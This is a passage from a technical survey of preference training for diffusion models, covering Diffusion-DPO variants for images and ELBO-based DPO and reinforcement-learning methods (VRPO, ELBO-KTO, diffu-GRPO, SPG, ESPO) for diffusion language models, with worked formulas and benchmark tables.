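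Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, go further and give every image a target of its own. They collect all the Pick-a-Pic images for a prompt, score them with PickScore, turn the scores into shares with a softmax and subtract the average share. With a temperature of 1, scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 give weights w_i of 0.094, 0.005, −0.019 and −0.079. The loss for N images is

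−Σ w_i s_i + (λ/N) Σ s_i², with its minimum at s_i = N w_i / (2λ)

This loss has a finite optimum, whereas Diffusion-DPO's keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows. Reaching the optimum requires a lower error on the best image, so the model can no longer succeed by raising its error on every image. However, the method again needs a reward model.

On GenEval, Wang and colleagues' method raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.4% to 51.4% and SDXL from 55.1% to 59.2%, compared with 43.3% and 57.2% for Diffusion-DPO. However, SDXL's counting score fell from 42.8% to 39.7%. Most of the benefit remained when they discarded the detailed scores and kept only which image in each group was best. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then reached a PickScore of 21.94, against 21.99 with the full scores and 21.50 for Diffusion-DPO.

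#### Moving the contrast into sampling

Jiang and colleagues avoid training any network to make worse predictions. They fine-tune one copy of the model on winners and another on losers, both with the ordinary denoising loss, and combine the predictions at each sampling step:

ε = ε_ref + w · (ε_winners − ε_losers)

This works like classifier-free guidance, with the preference in place of the prompt. If the reference model predicts a noise value of 0.30 for a pixel and the two copies predict 0.28 and 0.31, a strength of w = 5 gives 0.30 + 5 × (0.28 − 0.31) = 0.15. Since w amplifies small differences, 500 training steps were enough, which limits overfitting. The scores improved up to a strength of about 6 and then fell. With SDXL, the average win rate against the original model was 70.8%, compared with 65.2% for Diffusion-DPO. Running several networks slows generation, but Jiang and colleagues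 distilled the combination into a single model.

#### A different divergence

Li and colleagues locate the fault elsewhere. They show that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises a forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises a model for missing any kind of image that the ideal policy would produce. A model that can't represent the ideal policy exactly will then spread itself too widely. Their own method, DMPO, minimises the reverse divergence, which penalises images that the ideal policy would rarely produce. If u is the quantity inside Diffusion-DPO's sigmoid, the new loss is

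σ(u) log(σ(u) / (1 − α)) + σ(−u) log(σ(−u) / α)

With α = 0.01, the minimum is at u = log 99, or about 4.6, so the gap between winner and loser has a finite target. But the loss still depends only on u, so the winner can get worse. Both updates in the example have u = 0.75 and the same DMPO loss, 0.857.

DMPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO shrinks as the base model gets stronger. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, its ImageReward score was higher by 0.47 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.10 on SDXL and 0.02 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Li and colleagues evaluated their best DMPO checkpoint but used the released Diffusion-DPO models for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL comparisons. In a small artificial experiment, preferred points came from two clusters in a ratio of 6 to 4, and DMPO concentrated on the larger one. With human preferences, DMPO could similarly favor the majority's taste over everyone else's.

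### Which steps and regions does the preference concern?

A person may prefer one image because of a single detail, but Diffusion-DPO applies the preference evenly to the whole image and all noise levels.

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023) introduced D3PO, which applies each preference to the denoising steps that produced the images. The model generates two images from the same starting noise and keeps both trajectories. A person picks one image or declares a tie, and training compares the two trajectories at every step. D3PO therefore doesn't need forward noising, but it does need new human judgements during training. It also treats every step of the winning trajectory as better than the corresponding step of the other, dividing credit as crudely as Flow-GRPO does.

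Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO) judges the intermediate steps separately, using a reward model that can score noisy images. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *ToPO* that this brings back the learned reward model that Diffusion-DPO had removed. They instead use the frozen reference model to decide how much weight each part of the image and each noise level gets. The model receives both images with the same added noise, at four noise levels, and the places and levels where its errors on the two images differ most get the most weight. Its attention maps, which link words to image regions, then give extra weight to differences that the prompt mentions. If the prompt asks for a robot with a number on its chest, the digits should count for more than the background.

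In a blind study of SDXL with 16 participants and 300 prompts, people preferred ToPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% of comparisons, with ties allowed. It is less clear that ToPO's weights work for the stated reason. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the full method had a PickScore of 21.54, compared with 21.24 with equal weights. Randomly shuffling the weights gave 21.38, so nearly half the gain remained even when the weights were no longer in the right places. Each result comes from a single training run.

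Lu and colleagues' method, InPO, runs the deterministic sampler backwards from a finished image to estimate a noisy image that would lead to it, and trains on that estimate. Adding random noise instead can give a noisy image from which the model might have produced something else. InPO needed only 400 training steps on SDXL. Wang and colleagues compared it with Diffusion-DPO on the HPD prompt set. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, InPO had an ImageReward score of 0.81 and Diffusion-DPO had 0.31. On SDXL the two were almost equal, at 1.07 and 1.08.

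### Better examples

A preference label records only that one image is better than another, and both may be poor. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore use professional photographs as the preferred images. They create each rejected image by having an older model repaint the most eye-catching part of the photograph. The repainting usually leaves visible flaws, so nobody needs to compare the images by hand.

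Photographs differ a lot from what the model generates, so training has two stages. The first teaches the model to tell real images from its own samples, which moves its output towards the real ones. The second applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to the photographs and their damaged copies. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first stage alone raised PickScore from 20.65 to 20.87, the second alone to 20.74, and both to 21.04. Diffusion-DPO reached 21.03 with 851,000 pairs, while Chen and colleagues used 512.

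The difference was larger on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DeQA, the measure of image quality, fell from 4.09 to 3.96 with Diffusion-DPO but rose to 4.26 with the photographs. This may be because the model was already better than the ones that generated the Pick-a-Pic images, so even the preferred images were poor examples for it.

With popular AI-generated images from the website Civitai as winners, the same two stages brought Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 21.57, well above the result with photographs. Good examples and the first training stage seem to matter more than whether the winners are real photographs.

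### Stored pairs or fresh ones?

Stored pairs contain other models' successes and mistakes. To learn from its own mistakes, a model can generate new pairs during training, but a person or an automatic scorer has to judge them. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran an online version of Diffusion-DPO in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. For each prompt, the model generated eight images in 10 steps, and five automatic scorers ranked them. The images with the best and worst average ranks became the pair.

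Hu and colleagues also tried to drop the Bradley–Terry assumption. Suppose three people rank three images, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single score per image can represent this cycle, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three images the same score. One can instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy against which no other policy's images would win more than half the time, apart from a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

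The only change that the resulting method, Diff.-NPO, makes to the Diffusion-DPO loss is to compare the model's errors with a weighted mixture of errors from the reference model and the previous round's model. An equal mixture worked best, with a PickScore of 21.48 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 21.26 with the reference model alone. But this doesn't test the case for cyclical preferences, because an average rank puts the eight images in a single order, so the training labels for a group contain no cycles. The gain more likely comes from letting the model move away from the original in stages.

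Jiang et al. and Hu et al. both tested their models on Parti-Prompts, a varied set of prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a trained model's image outscored the original model's. The first two columns of results average the results from the five scorers that both teams used. The last column uses only CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Method | Pairs | SD 1.5 | SDXL | SDXL, CLIP only |
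|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Stored | 61.8 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| Separate winner and loser models | Stored | 68.2 | 69.9 | 62.0 |
| SPO | Partly fresh | 60.2 | 73.6 | 31.7 |
| Online Diffusion-DPO | Fresh | 71.1 | 72.0 | 47.3 |
| Diff.-NPO | Fresh | 72.6 | 77.0 | 45.8 |

With the same loss function, fresh pairs added eight or nine points. Some of this advantage is probably artificial, because the five scorers that judged the results had also labelled the fresh pairs. The two teams' sampling settings may have differed too. The last column shows that, on SDXL, both methods with stored pairs improved the match between image and prompt, while all the methods with fresh pairs made it worse. By this measure, SPO did worse than the original model on more than two-thirds of the prompts, despite its high average.

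Fresh pairs aren't enough if the model learns only from the preferred images. When Hu and colleagues trained SDXL only on the winners from its own 10-step samples, it won just 43% of comparisons with the original model. The samples were rough, so even the best of eight was a poor training example.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Diffusion-DPO raised PickScore by 0.58 in experiments by Li and colleagues and by 0.28 in those by Chen and colleagues, while Flow-GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, raised it by 1.59. The test prompts differed, and the comparison favours Flow-GRPO because it trained on PickScore itself. Chen and colleagues also found that Flow-GRPO's images had a more uniform style. Training the Flow-GRPO model further on their photograph pairs made its lighting and colours more natural and raised its scores again. Stored pairs can therefore be useful after online training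 as well as in place of it.

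## How are preference pairs used to train diffusion language models?

Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors in place of an image's log-probability, which is too hard to compute. For masked diffusion language models, the natural replacement is the ELBO, since pretraining already maximises it. Zhu and colleagues developed this version of DPO in 2025 and used it to train LLaDA 1.5 from LLaDA Instruct, which had learned to follow instructions from examples. Their main difficulty was that training has to rely on random estimates of the ELBO, which are noisy.

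### From noisy estimates to a biased loss

Write B_θ(y) and B_ref(y) for the ELBO of an answer y under the model in training and under the reference model. Each pair gets a preference score

s = β · {[B_θ(y_w) − B_ref(y_w)] − [B_θ(y_l) − B_ref(y_l)]}

and the loss is −log σ(s). This is the ordinary DPO loss with a bound in place of each log-probability. As with images, only the difference between the two brackets matters, and the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely.

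Computing the ELBO exactly would require a network pass for every possible masking of the answer, so Zhu and colleagues sample a few maskings. For an answer of L tokens, they draw a number l between 1 and L, mask l tokens at random, add up the log-probabilities of the masked tokens and multiply by L/l. This estimate has the same average as LLaDA's original formula, which masks each token with probability t, but it varies less because the number of masks no longer fluctuates around its expected value.

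These estimates are right on average, and so is the score, because it only adds and subtracts them. But the loss is too high on average, again by Jensen's inequality. Suppose a pair's true score is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31, and its estimated score is −1 or 3 with equal chance. The two estimates give losses of 1.31 and 0.05, which average 0.68. The noise also distorts the weight σ(−s) that DPO gives the pair in each update. Here the weight should be 0.27, but it averages 0.39. Training on more pairs averages out the variance but doesn't remove the bias, since every pair has it.

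Zhu and colleagues prove that, averaged over pairs, the bias is at most the standard deviation of the estimated score, and the variance that the estimates add to the loss is at most four times the score's variance. These bounds are loose, since in the example the bias is 0.37 and the standard deviation is 2, but reducing the score's variance lowers both of them.

### Three ways to reduce the noise

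The resulting method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), combines three techniques. The simplest is to average each ELBO estimate over more maskings. With n independent maskings, the variance falls as 1/n, but preference training takes n times as much computation.

VRPO also spreads the maskings over as many noise levels as possible. If an estimate uses n_t noise levels with n_y maskings at each, its variance is

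V_t / n_t + V_y / (n_t · n_y)

where V_t comes from the choice of noise level and V_y from the choice of which tokens to mask. For a fixed total n = n_t · n_y, the second term stays the same and the first is smallest when n_t = n. Each level should therefore get one masked copy of the answer.

Finally, the trained model and the reference model see the same masked copies. Take the two-word text "A B" again. Let the reference model have the same four probabilities as before: 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B with both masked, 0.9 for B given A, and 0.8 for A given B. Suppose training raises them to 0.66, 0.33, 0.92 and 0.84. One masking then gives the following estimates:

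| Masked words | Reference model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (half the time) | −1.71 | −1.52 | 0.19 |
| Only A (a quarter) | −0.45 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Only B (a quarter) | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Average | −1.02 | −0.89 | 0.13 |

When the two models share a masking, the estimated difference always lies between 0.04 and 0.19. With separate maskings, it ranges from about −1.3 to 1.5, and its variance is more than 200 times as large. Most of the noise comes from how hard a masking is to fill in, and a masking that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

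Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, but the usual name is common random numbers. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses that name when describing VRPO. Antithetic sampling normally pairs draws with opposite errors, so that the errors cancel when summed. Bie and colleagues do something similar when they fine-tune LLaDA2.0 on example answers. They include each text twice in a batch and mask in the second copy exactly the tokens they left visible in the first.

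Sharing the masks and spreading them over noise levels take no extra computation. Both could also reduce the variance of the KL penalty in online reinforcement learning, which is estimated from the difference between the same two ELBOs.

### What LLaDA 1.5 gained

Zhu and colleagues trained for one pass over 350,000 pairs, with β = 0.2 and eight maskings per ELBO. Training took 405 H100 GPU hours, less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining.

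| Benchmark | Task | LLaDA Instruct | LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 78.6 | 83.3 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| MBPP | Programming | 41.0 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check | 62.2 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult requests, automatic judge | 10.0 | 14.3 |
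| AlignBench | Chinese requests, scored out of 10 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| MTBench | Conversation, scored out of 10 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

Every score rose, though MATH and MTBench scores rose only slightly. In one published example, the prompt asks the model to repeat a request word for word and then suggest two names for a tonic. LLaDA Instruct repeats the request and stops, while LLaDA 1.5 also gives two names. The training made little difference on tests of general knowledge, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, fell from 37.0% to 35.7%. Zhu and colleagues suspect an "alignment tax", a loss of basic ability that sometimes comes with preference training.

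Sampler settings also affect the comparison between LLaDA Instruct and LLaDA 1.5. For each model and benchmark, Zhu and colleagues tried several answer lengths and block sizes and reported the best result. Both models had the same chance to benefit from this tuning, but the gaps between their scores reflect differences in settings as well as in the models. On GPQA, for instance, LLaDA Instruct did best with 64 tokens per answer and LLaDA 1.5 with 256, which leaves far more room for reasoning.

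In an independent test, Jindal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare the two models' answers to the test prompts of two preference datasets. Counting a tie as half a win, LLaDA 1.5 won 57.2% of the comparisons on one dataset and 60.3% on the other. People would probably notice an improvement of that size only over many answers.

### Does less noise make a better model?

To test the three measures, Zhu and colleagues trained the model again with other sampling schemes. The table gives four of their nine benchmarks.

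| Maskings per ELBO | Same masks for both models | Variance of score | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, at 8 noise levels | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4, at 4 noise levels | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 4, at 2 noise levels | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| 4, at 1 noise level | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
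| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4, at 4 noise levels | No | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

As long as the models share their masks, less noise generally goes with better results. The run with one masking scored lowest, or tied for lowest, on seven of the nine benchmarks. With about an eighth of the computation, it still achieved 3.5 of the 4.3 points that LLaDA 1.5 gained on Arena-Hard, but only 1.5 of the 4.7 on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues did not try one masking with eight times as many pairs, which would be a fairer comparison with eight maskings.

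The variances are rough estimates because they come from only 128 pairs. Fitting the formula above to the runs with four noise levels and with one gives V_t = 6.8 and V_y = 2.0. The predicted variance at two levels is then 3.9, reasonably close to the measured 4.7, but the prediction for a single masking is 8.8, far below the measured 44.0.

The last row is the awkward one. Separate masks made the variance of the score about a thousand times larger, yet most benchmarks fell only slightly and Arena-Hard rose from 13.9 to 15.6. The gradient explains why training survived:

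∇loss = −β · σ(−s) · [∇B_θ(y_w) − ∇B_θ(y_l)]

The bracket sets the direction of the update. The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing to the bracket, so the bracket is equally noisy with shared and with separate masks. Sharing affects only the weight σ(−s), which always lies between 0 and 1. A variance of 2183.7 means a standard deviation of 47, so the weight is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and which pairs count is random. Training then resembles DPO on a random subset of the data, without the usual down-weighting of pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

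This account fits the measured gradient variance, which grew about fourfold but stayed below that of the run with one masking. Zhu and colleagues measured it in a single layer because storing full gradients would have taken too much memory. On most benchmarks, the results with separate masks also fall between those with four shared maskings and one. The variance of the score is therefore a poor predictor of how well training will go, at least when the noise comes from the reference model.

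The improvement on Arena-Hard is harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks expose the model to more varied data. But the model in training is given four masked copies of each answer either way, and only the copies given to the reference model change. The model may instead move further from the reference without the fading weight, which may raise its scores from an automatic judge. The improvement could also be due to chance. The score of 15.6 stands out from the other five runs, which all scored between 13.4 and 14.3, but each setting has only one score.

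A second team's results favour VRPO on the same kind of task. In *AR-MAP*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained SDAR-8B, a diffusion model built from the autoregressive Qwen3-8B. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 57.1 to 66.7 with plain ELBO-based DPO and to 70.3 with VRPO, so plain DPO achieved nearly three-quarters of VRPO's gain. The largest differences were on open-ended requests, where VRPO scored 68.3 against 59.5 on AlpacaEval and 68.1 against 61.1 on Arena-Hard.

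Lin and colleagues did better still by avoiding the ELBO during training. They trained Qwen3-8B itself with ordinary DPO, subtracted its old weights from its new ones, and added a multiple of the difference to SDAR's weights. This raised the average to 72.2. They chose the multiple by checking how often the merged model favoured the preferred answer in 4,096 training pairs, and settled on 2 for mathematics, 3 for truthfulness and 4 for helpfulness. The choice matters a great deal, since accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.8% to 60.4% with 3 instead of 2. The method also needs an autoregressive model with the same architecture and closely related weights, which LLaDA lacks because it was trained from scratch.

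### How much human preference do the pairs contain?

In the derivation, y_w is the answer that a person preferred, but this is only partly true of the 350,000 pairs used to train LLaDA 1.5. Zhu and colleagues collected the pairs internally, removed near-duplicates and low-quality samples, and ranked the rest with a reward model. They then replaced some of the preferred answers with outputs from stronger language models. They do not report how many comparisons came from people. About 35% of the data is creative writing, 18% knowledge questions and 14% mathematics, with a small portion on safety.

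When a stronger model wrote the preferred answers, the model being trained is partly learning to imitate it. Some of the improvement on GSM8K may therefore come from seeing better solutions rather than from contrasting them with worse ones. Zhu and colleagues don't report a control trained only on the preferred answers with the ordinary denoising loss. That control matters because Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, did better when trained this way on preferred images alone than with Diffusion-DPO.

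*DIFFA-2* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) moves further from human judgement by using pairs that reflect accuracy rather than taste. It applies VRPO, with four maskings, to a LLaDA-based model that answers questions about recordings. In each of the roughly 3,000 pairs, the preferred answer is a reference answer, and a language model wrote the rejected one to be plausible but wrong about something audible, such as the speaker's gender or the rhythm. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 69.6% on one audio-understanding benchmark and from 59.4% to 60.5% on another.

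ELBO-KTO, by Jindal and colleagues, trains on single answers labeled good or bad instead of pairs. It is the text counterpart of Diffusion-KTO, but it replaces the change in denoising error with B_θ(y) − B_ref(y), minus the batch average of this difference. Subtracting the average raised the win rate against LLaDA Instruct by 5 to 9 points. Each example needs half as many network passes as a pair, and the method keeps VRPO's shared masks.

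By the same GPT-4o-mini test, ELBO-KTO beat LLaDA Instruct in 65.9% and 62.3% of comparisons, ahead of LLaDA 1.5 on both datasets. However, ELBO-KTO had trained on examples from those datasets, while LLaDA 1.5 had not. Jindal and colleagues found that removing good answers from the training data hurt performance much more than removing bad ones, which again suggests that much of the benefit comes from imitating good answers.

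Ma and colleagues present VRPO and ELBO-KTO as the ways to align diffusion language models with human feedback. Both can use it, but neither method's developers had people compare the trained models' answers. Jindal and colleagues name human evaluation as future work.

### Preference training at 100 billion parameters

Bie and colleagues included a DPO stage when training LLaDA2.0, which has 16 and 100 billion parameter versions. They used 1.5 million pairs on general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and other subjects, more than four times as many as Zhu and colleagues used. They do not explain who or what chose the preferred answers.

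LLaDA2.0 generates text in blocks of 32 tokens. It finishes the blocks from left to right and fills in the tokens within a block by diffusion. The log-probability of an answer is then exactly the sum of the log-probabilities of its blocks, each given the prompt and the blocks before it. Only the order within each block is uncertain, so the ELBO can go block by block:

B(y) = Σ_k ELBO(block k | prompt, blocks 1 to k − 1)

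One network pass computes the whole sum. The network receives a masked copy and a clean copy of the answer, and each masked block attends only to itself and the clean blocks before it. The blocks have the same fixed order in training and generation, so this ELBO also matches the sampler more closely than LLaDA's does.

The loss is otherwise the same as before, with β = 0.1, but Bie and colleagues estimate each ELBO from one random masking instead of eight. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, using one masking was the weakest choice with shared masks. It may do less harm here because every block of a long answer has its own random masks, so some of the noise averages out within the answer. The larger dataset would also average out variance, though not bias. Bie and colleagues don't report the variance, compare different numbers of maskings, or specify whether the two models share their masks.

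The finished 100-billion-parameter model averages 73.2 on 47 benchmarks, close to the 73.6 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an autoregressive model. An earlier preview version averaged 66.0, but that comparison covers the whole of training, not DPO alone. Bie and colleagues give no scores for the model just before and just after DPO, so its effect can't be separated from the rest of training. They do isolate some other choices, including the block size and an extra loss that made the model more confident and raised its speed from 383 to 535 tokens per second.

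LLaDA2.0's benchmarks would make the effect of DPO hard to see in any case. Its "Agent & Alignment" category tests tool use and instruction following, and none of the category's four benchmarks measures which of two answers people prefer. LLaDA2.0 therefore shows that ELBO-based DPO can run at this scale, but DPO's contribution to the scores is unknown.

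## Can online reinforcement learning rely on an estimated text probability?

In DPO, a pair's weight stays between 0 and 1 however wrong the estimate is. Online reinforcement learning has no such limit. Each update multiplies an answer's gradient by a likelihood ratio, which is the exponential of an estimated difference in log-probability, so an error of 5 in that difference changes the ratio by a factor of about 148.

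Most experiments on this problem reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems and puzzles, or code that must pass tests. They therefore test the optimiser more than the model's agreement with human preferences.

### One pass over a blank answer

In *d1*, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) were the first to train a large masked diffusion model with policy gradients. Their algorithm, diffu-GRPO, has the model write an answer over many steps as usual, then scores it with the mean-field estimate, which takes one pass over a fully masked answer. For "A B", the estimate gives 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, and GRPO computes its token-level ratios from these probabilities. LLaDA's developers average 128 maskings to score a text, but differentiating through that many passes during training would take too much memory and computation.

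*DiFFPO* (2025) points out that the single pass leaves out the tokens that the model could already see when it made each choice. Suppose a solution ends with "12 apples". The model might give "12" a probability of 0.95 when it can see the preceding working, but only 0.05 when the whole solution is masked. If the solution is correct, diffu-GRPO raises the 0.05. The 0.95 may rise too, since the same parameters produce both, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does. *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this bias but uses the estimate because it takes only one pass per model.

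Zhao and colleagues also mask a random part of the prompt before each update. This varies the input slightly each time, which discourages the network from overfitting to the batch. They could then make 12 or 24 updates per batch instead of the typical 2, so they needed fewer new answers. Masking 10% or 30% of the prompt worked slightly better than masking nothing, but masking 70% led to a sharp drop in reward after 3,000 steps.

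With answers of 256 tokens, diffu-GRPO raised LLaDA's accuracy from 76.7% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 32.4% to 37.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 31.3% on Countdown, where the model must combine three given numbers to reach a target, and from 6.7% to 12.9% on 4 × 4 Sudoku. These results are somewhat inflated because Zhao and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the best.

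### Context for every token

*DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each token some context. Its method, coupled-GRPO, makes two copies of an answer with complementary masks, as Bie and colleagues do for LLaDA2.0. For "The cat fell asleep", the copies might be "The ▢ fell ▢" and "▢ cat ▢ asleep". Each word is hidden in exactly one copy, where its probability is estimated from the two visible words. If each copy instead hid a random half of the words independently, a word would be visible in both copies a quarter of the time and get no estimate.

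Gong and colleagues prove that pairing the masks reduces the variance of the estimates. Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model on only 21,000 samples raised its score by 4.4% on EvalPlus, which runs the model's programs against a strict set of tests. The trained model also lost less accuracy than the original when they halved the number of generation steps.

Group diffusion policy optimisation (GDPO), another 2025 method, uses the ELBO of the whole answer but evaluates it at a few fixed noise levels instead of random ones, so only the choice of masked tokens is random. The answer "A B" has two levels, with one or two words masked. Two random draws may land on the same level, so their average can correspond to probabilities from 0.18 to 0.81. One draw at each level also takes two passes but gives either 0.38 or 0.34, close to the exact value of 0.36. A long answer has too many levels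 to cover, so GDPO uses only a few, which introduces a small bias.

Later methods are also designed to give a steadier estimate from few passes. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) computes the loss only at selected noise levels. Liu and colleagues restrict what the model explores during generation and skip redundant late refinements, which they prove reduces the variance of the likelihood estimate.

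### Pushing down a bad answer

Lowering the ELBO of a bad answer may not make that answer less likely, even if the ELBO is computed exactly, because the ELBO is only a lower bound on the answer's log-probability. Raising the ELBO of a good answer does raise the minimum its log-probability can be.

Suppose "A B" is a bad answer. An update lowers the probability of A given B from 0.8 to 0.2 but raises the probability of A in the blank text from 0.6 to 0.8.

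| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when A comes first | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Probability when B comes first | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| ELBO, expressed as a probability | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| True probability in random order | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Converted to a probability, the ELBO for the bad answer falls by 42%, but a sampler that fills positions in random order produces that answer as often as before. A sampler that always fills the first position first produces it more often than before.

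Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, therefore treat good and bad answers differently. Their sandwiched policy gradient raises the ELBO when the advantage is positive and lowers an upper bound when it is negative. If a ceiling comes down far enough, the probability underneath has to come down with it. For an answer of n tokens, the bound is

U(y) = (1/β) · Σ_i log E[(1/t) · 1(token i masked) · p_θ(y_i | masked text)^β] + C

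where β is now a number of at least 1, the average is over random times and maskings, and C does not depend on the model. The main difference from the ELBO is that the logarithm is outside the average.

With β = 1, the averages for "A B" are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. Their product is 0.42, which is above the true probability of 0.39. But after the update in the table, the product is 0.30, which is below the true probability. The constant C makes the formula a true upper bound. With T equal noise steps, C is (n²/β) · log T, or about 212,000 for 256 tokens, 128 steps and β = 1.5. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a bound that high rules nothing out.

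A better reason to expect the method to work is that it concentrates the update on contexts where the model is most likely to write the bad token. The probability of B is 0.3 with both words masked and 0.9 once A is visible. The ELBO's gradient gives the logarithms of these two probabilities equal weight, while the upper bound's gradient weights them in proportion to the probabilities themselves, 25% and 75%. Training on the upper bound also gains little from making an already unlikely token even less likely.

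An estimate of the upper bound from a few maskings is noisy and slightly biased, so Wang and colleagues average it equally with the ELBO. They also choose maskings that resemble generation, which fills in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right. They pick one block, mask some of its tokens, mask everything after it and leave nearly everything before it visible.

With 256-token answers, their method beat the best earlier reinforcement learning method by 3.6 points on GSM8K (86.1%), 2.6 on MATH500 (40.0%), 18.4 on Countdown (70.7%) and 27.0 on Sudoku (94.0%). There are only 288 completed 4 × 4 Sudoku grids, so a model could memorise them. Wang and colleagues made sure no solution appeared in both training and testing.

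They also varied the treatment of bad answers. These scores are averages over answers of 128, 256 and 512 tokens:

| Bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower the ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Lower the upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Lower the equal mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

On Countdown, learning from bad answers through the lower bound, supposedly the wrong one for them, raised the score by 21.6 points, and switching to the mixture added only 2.8. Replacing random masks with block-wise masks added 7.1 to the mixture's score. Most of the lead over earlier methods therefore comes from sources other than the upper bound, though the upper bound clearly helps on Sudoku.

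Wang and colleagues tested LLaDA 1.5 on the same puzzles. At 256 tokens, it scored 21.1% on Countdown and 26.9% on Sudoku, compared with 16.8% and 27.7% for LLaDA Instruct, so its training on preference pairs had barely changed its scores. A model can evidently improve on preference tests without getting much better at puzzles, and the reverse may also be true.

### The whole answer as one action

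The methods so far differ in whether they form a ratio for each token or for the whole answer. Coupled-GRPO splits the ELBO into one contribution per token. For "A B", these contributions correspond to 0.69 for A and 0.52 for B. Their product is 0.36, the ELBO of the text, but 0.52 is not the probability of B in any context. GRPO also clips each token's ratio separately, so the remaining contributions no longer add up to a bound on anything.

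Ou and colleagues keep the ELBO whole in their method, ESPO (ELBO-based sequence-level policy optimisation). Each answer gets one ratio, but the obvious formula, exp(ELBO_θ − ELBO_old), is unusable for long texts. Suppose the log-probability per token differs by just 0.05 between the current model and the one that wrote the answer. Over 256 tokens the difference is 12.8, and the ratio is about 362,000. ESPO divides the difference by the answer's length L:

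ρ = exp((ELBO_θ(y) − ELBO_old(y)) / L)

Dividing by the length brings the ratio to about 1.05, well within an ordinary clip range. But this ratio is the 256th root of the one that would correct for using old answers, so it corrects for very little. In effect, it limits the average change per token, and training still needs answers that are not too old.

To check both choices, Ou and colleagues trained LLaDA on Sudoku in four ways:

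| | Mean-field estimate | ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| One ratio per token | Hardly learned | Rose at first, then collapsed |
| One ratio per answer | Hardly learned | Rose steadily to the highest reward |

The results favour ESPO's combination, but they are training curves for only one puzzle. Training with the mean-field estimate can also improve accuracy on Sudoku. When the same team applied diffu-GRPO to Dream-7B, another diffusion language model, average accuracy rose from 8.5% to 61.7%.

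GRPO's usual estimate of the KL penalty can also become very large. The estimate is exp(−d) − 1 + d, where d is the trained model's ELBO minus the reference model's, and it is again about 362,000 when d = −12.8. Ou and colleagues instead use d²/2, which is about 82 for the same d. In their Sudoku test, the model trained well with the squared estimate but stayed at a low reward with the exponential one. Training collapsed when they used d itself, because its gradient averages to zero over fresh samples and so adds noise without pulling the model back toward the reference model.

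Extra maskings increase training time proportionally less in online reinforcement learning than in DPO, because generating the answers takes most of the computation. Going from one masking to four raised the time for 100 training steps on code from 5.6 to 9.1 hours, whereas the same change would roughly quadruple VRPO's training time. Using two maskings sped up learning considerably on Sudoku but made little difference on Countdown. ESPO uses two maskings and combines VRPO's shared masks with coupled-GRPO's complementary pairs.

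ESPO raised LLaDA's average accuracy from 18.7% to 81.0% on Countdown and from 15.7% to 86.0% on Sudoku, but by only 6.1 points on GSM8K, 2.5 on MATH and 2.3 on HumanEval. The puzzles require a narrow skill that the original model lacked, and a program can generate endless examples of them. Answering people's requests well is a different kind of task, so the puzzle gains are weak evidence of how well ESPO would work with a preference reward.

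### Why training collapses

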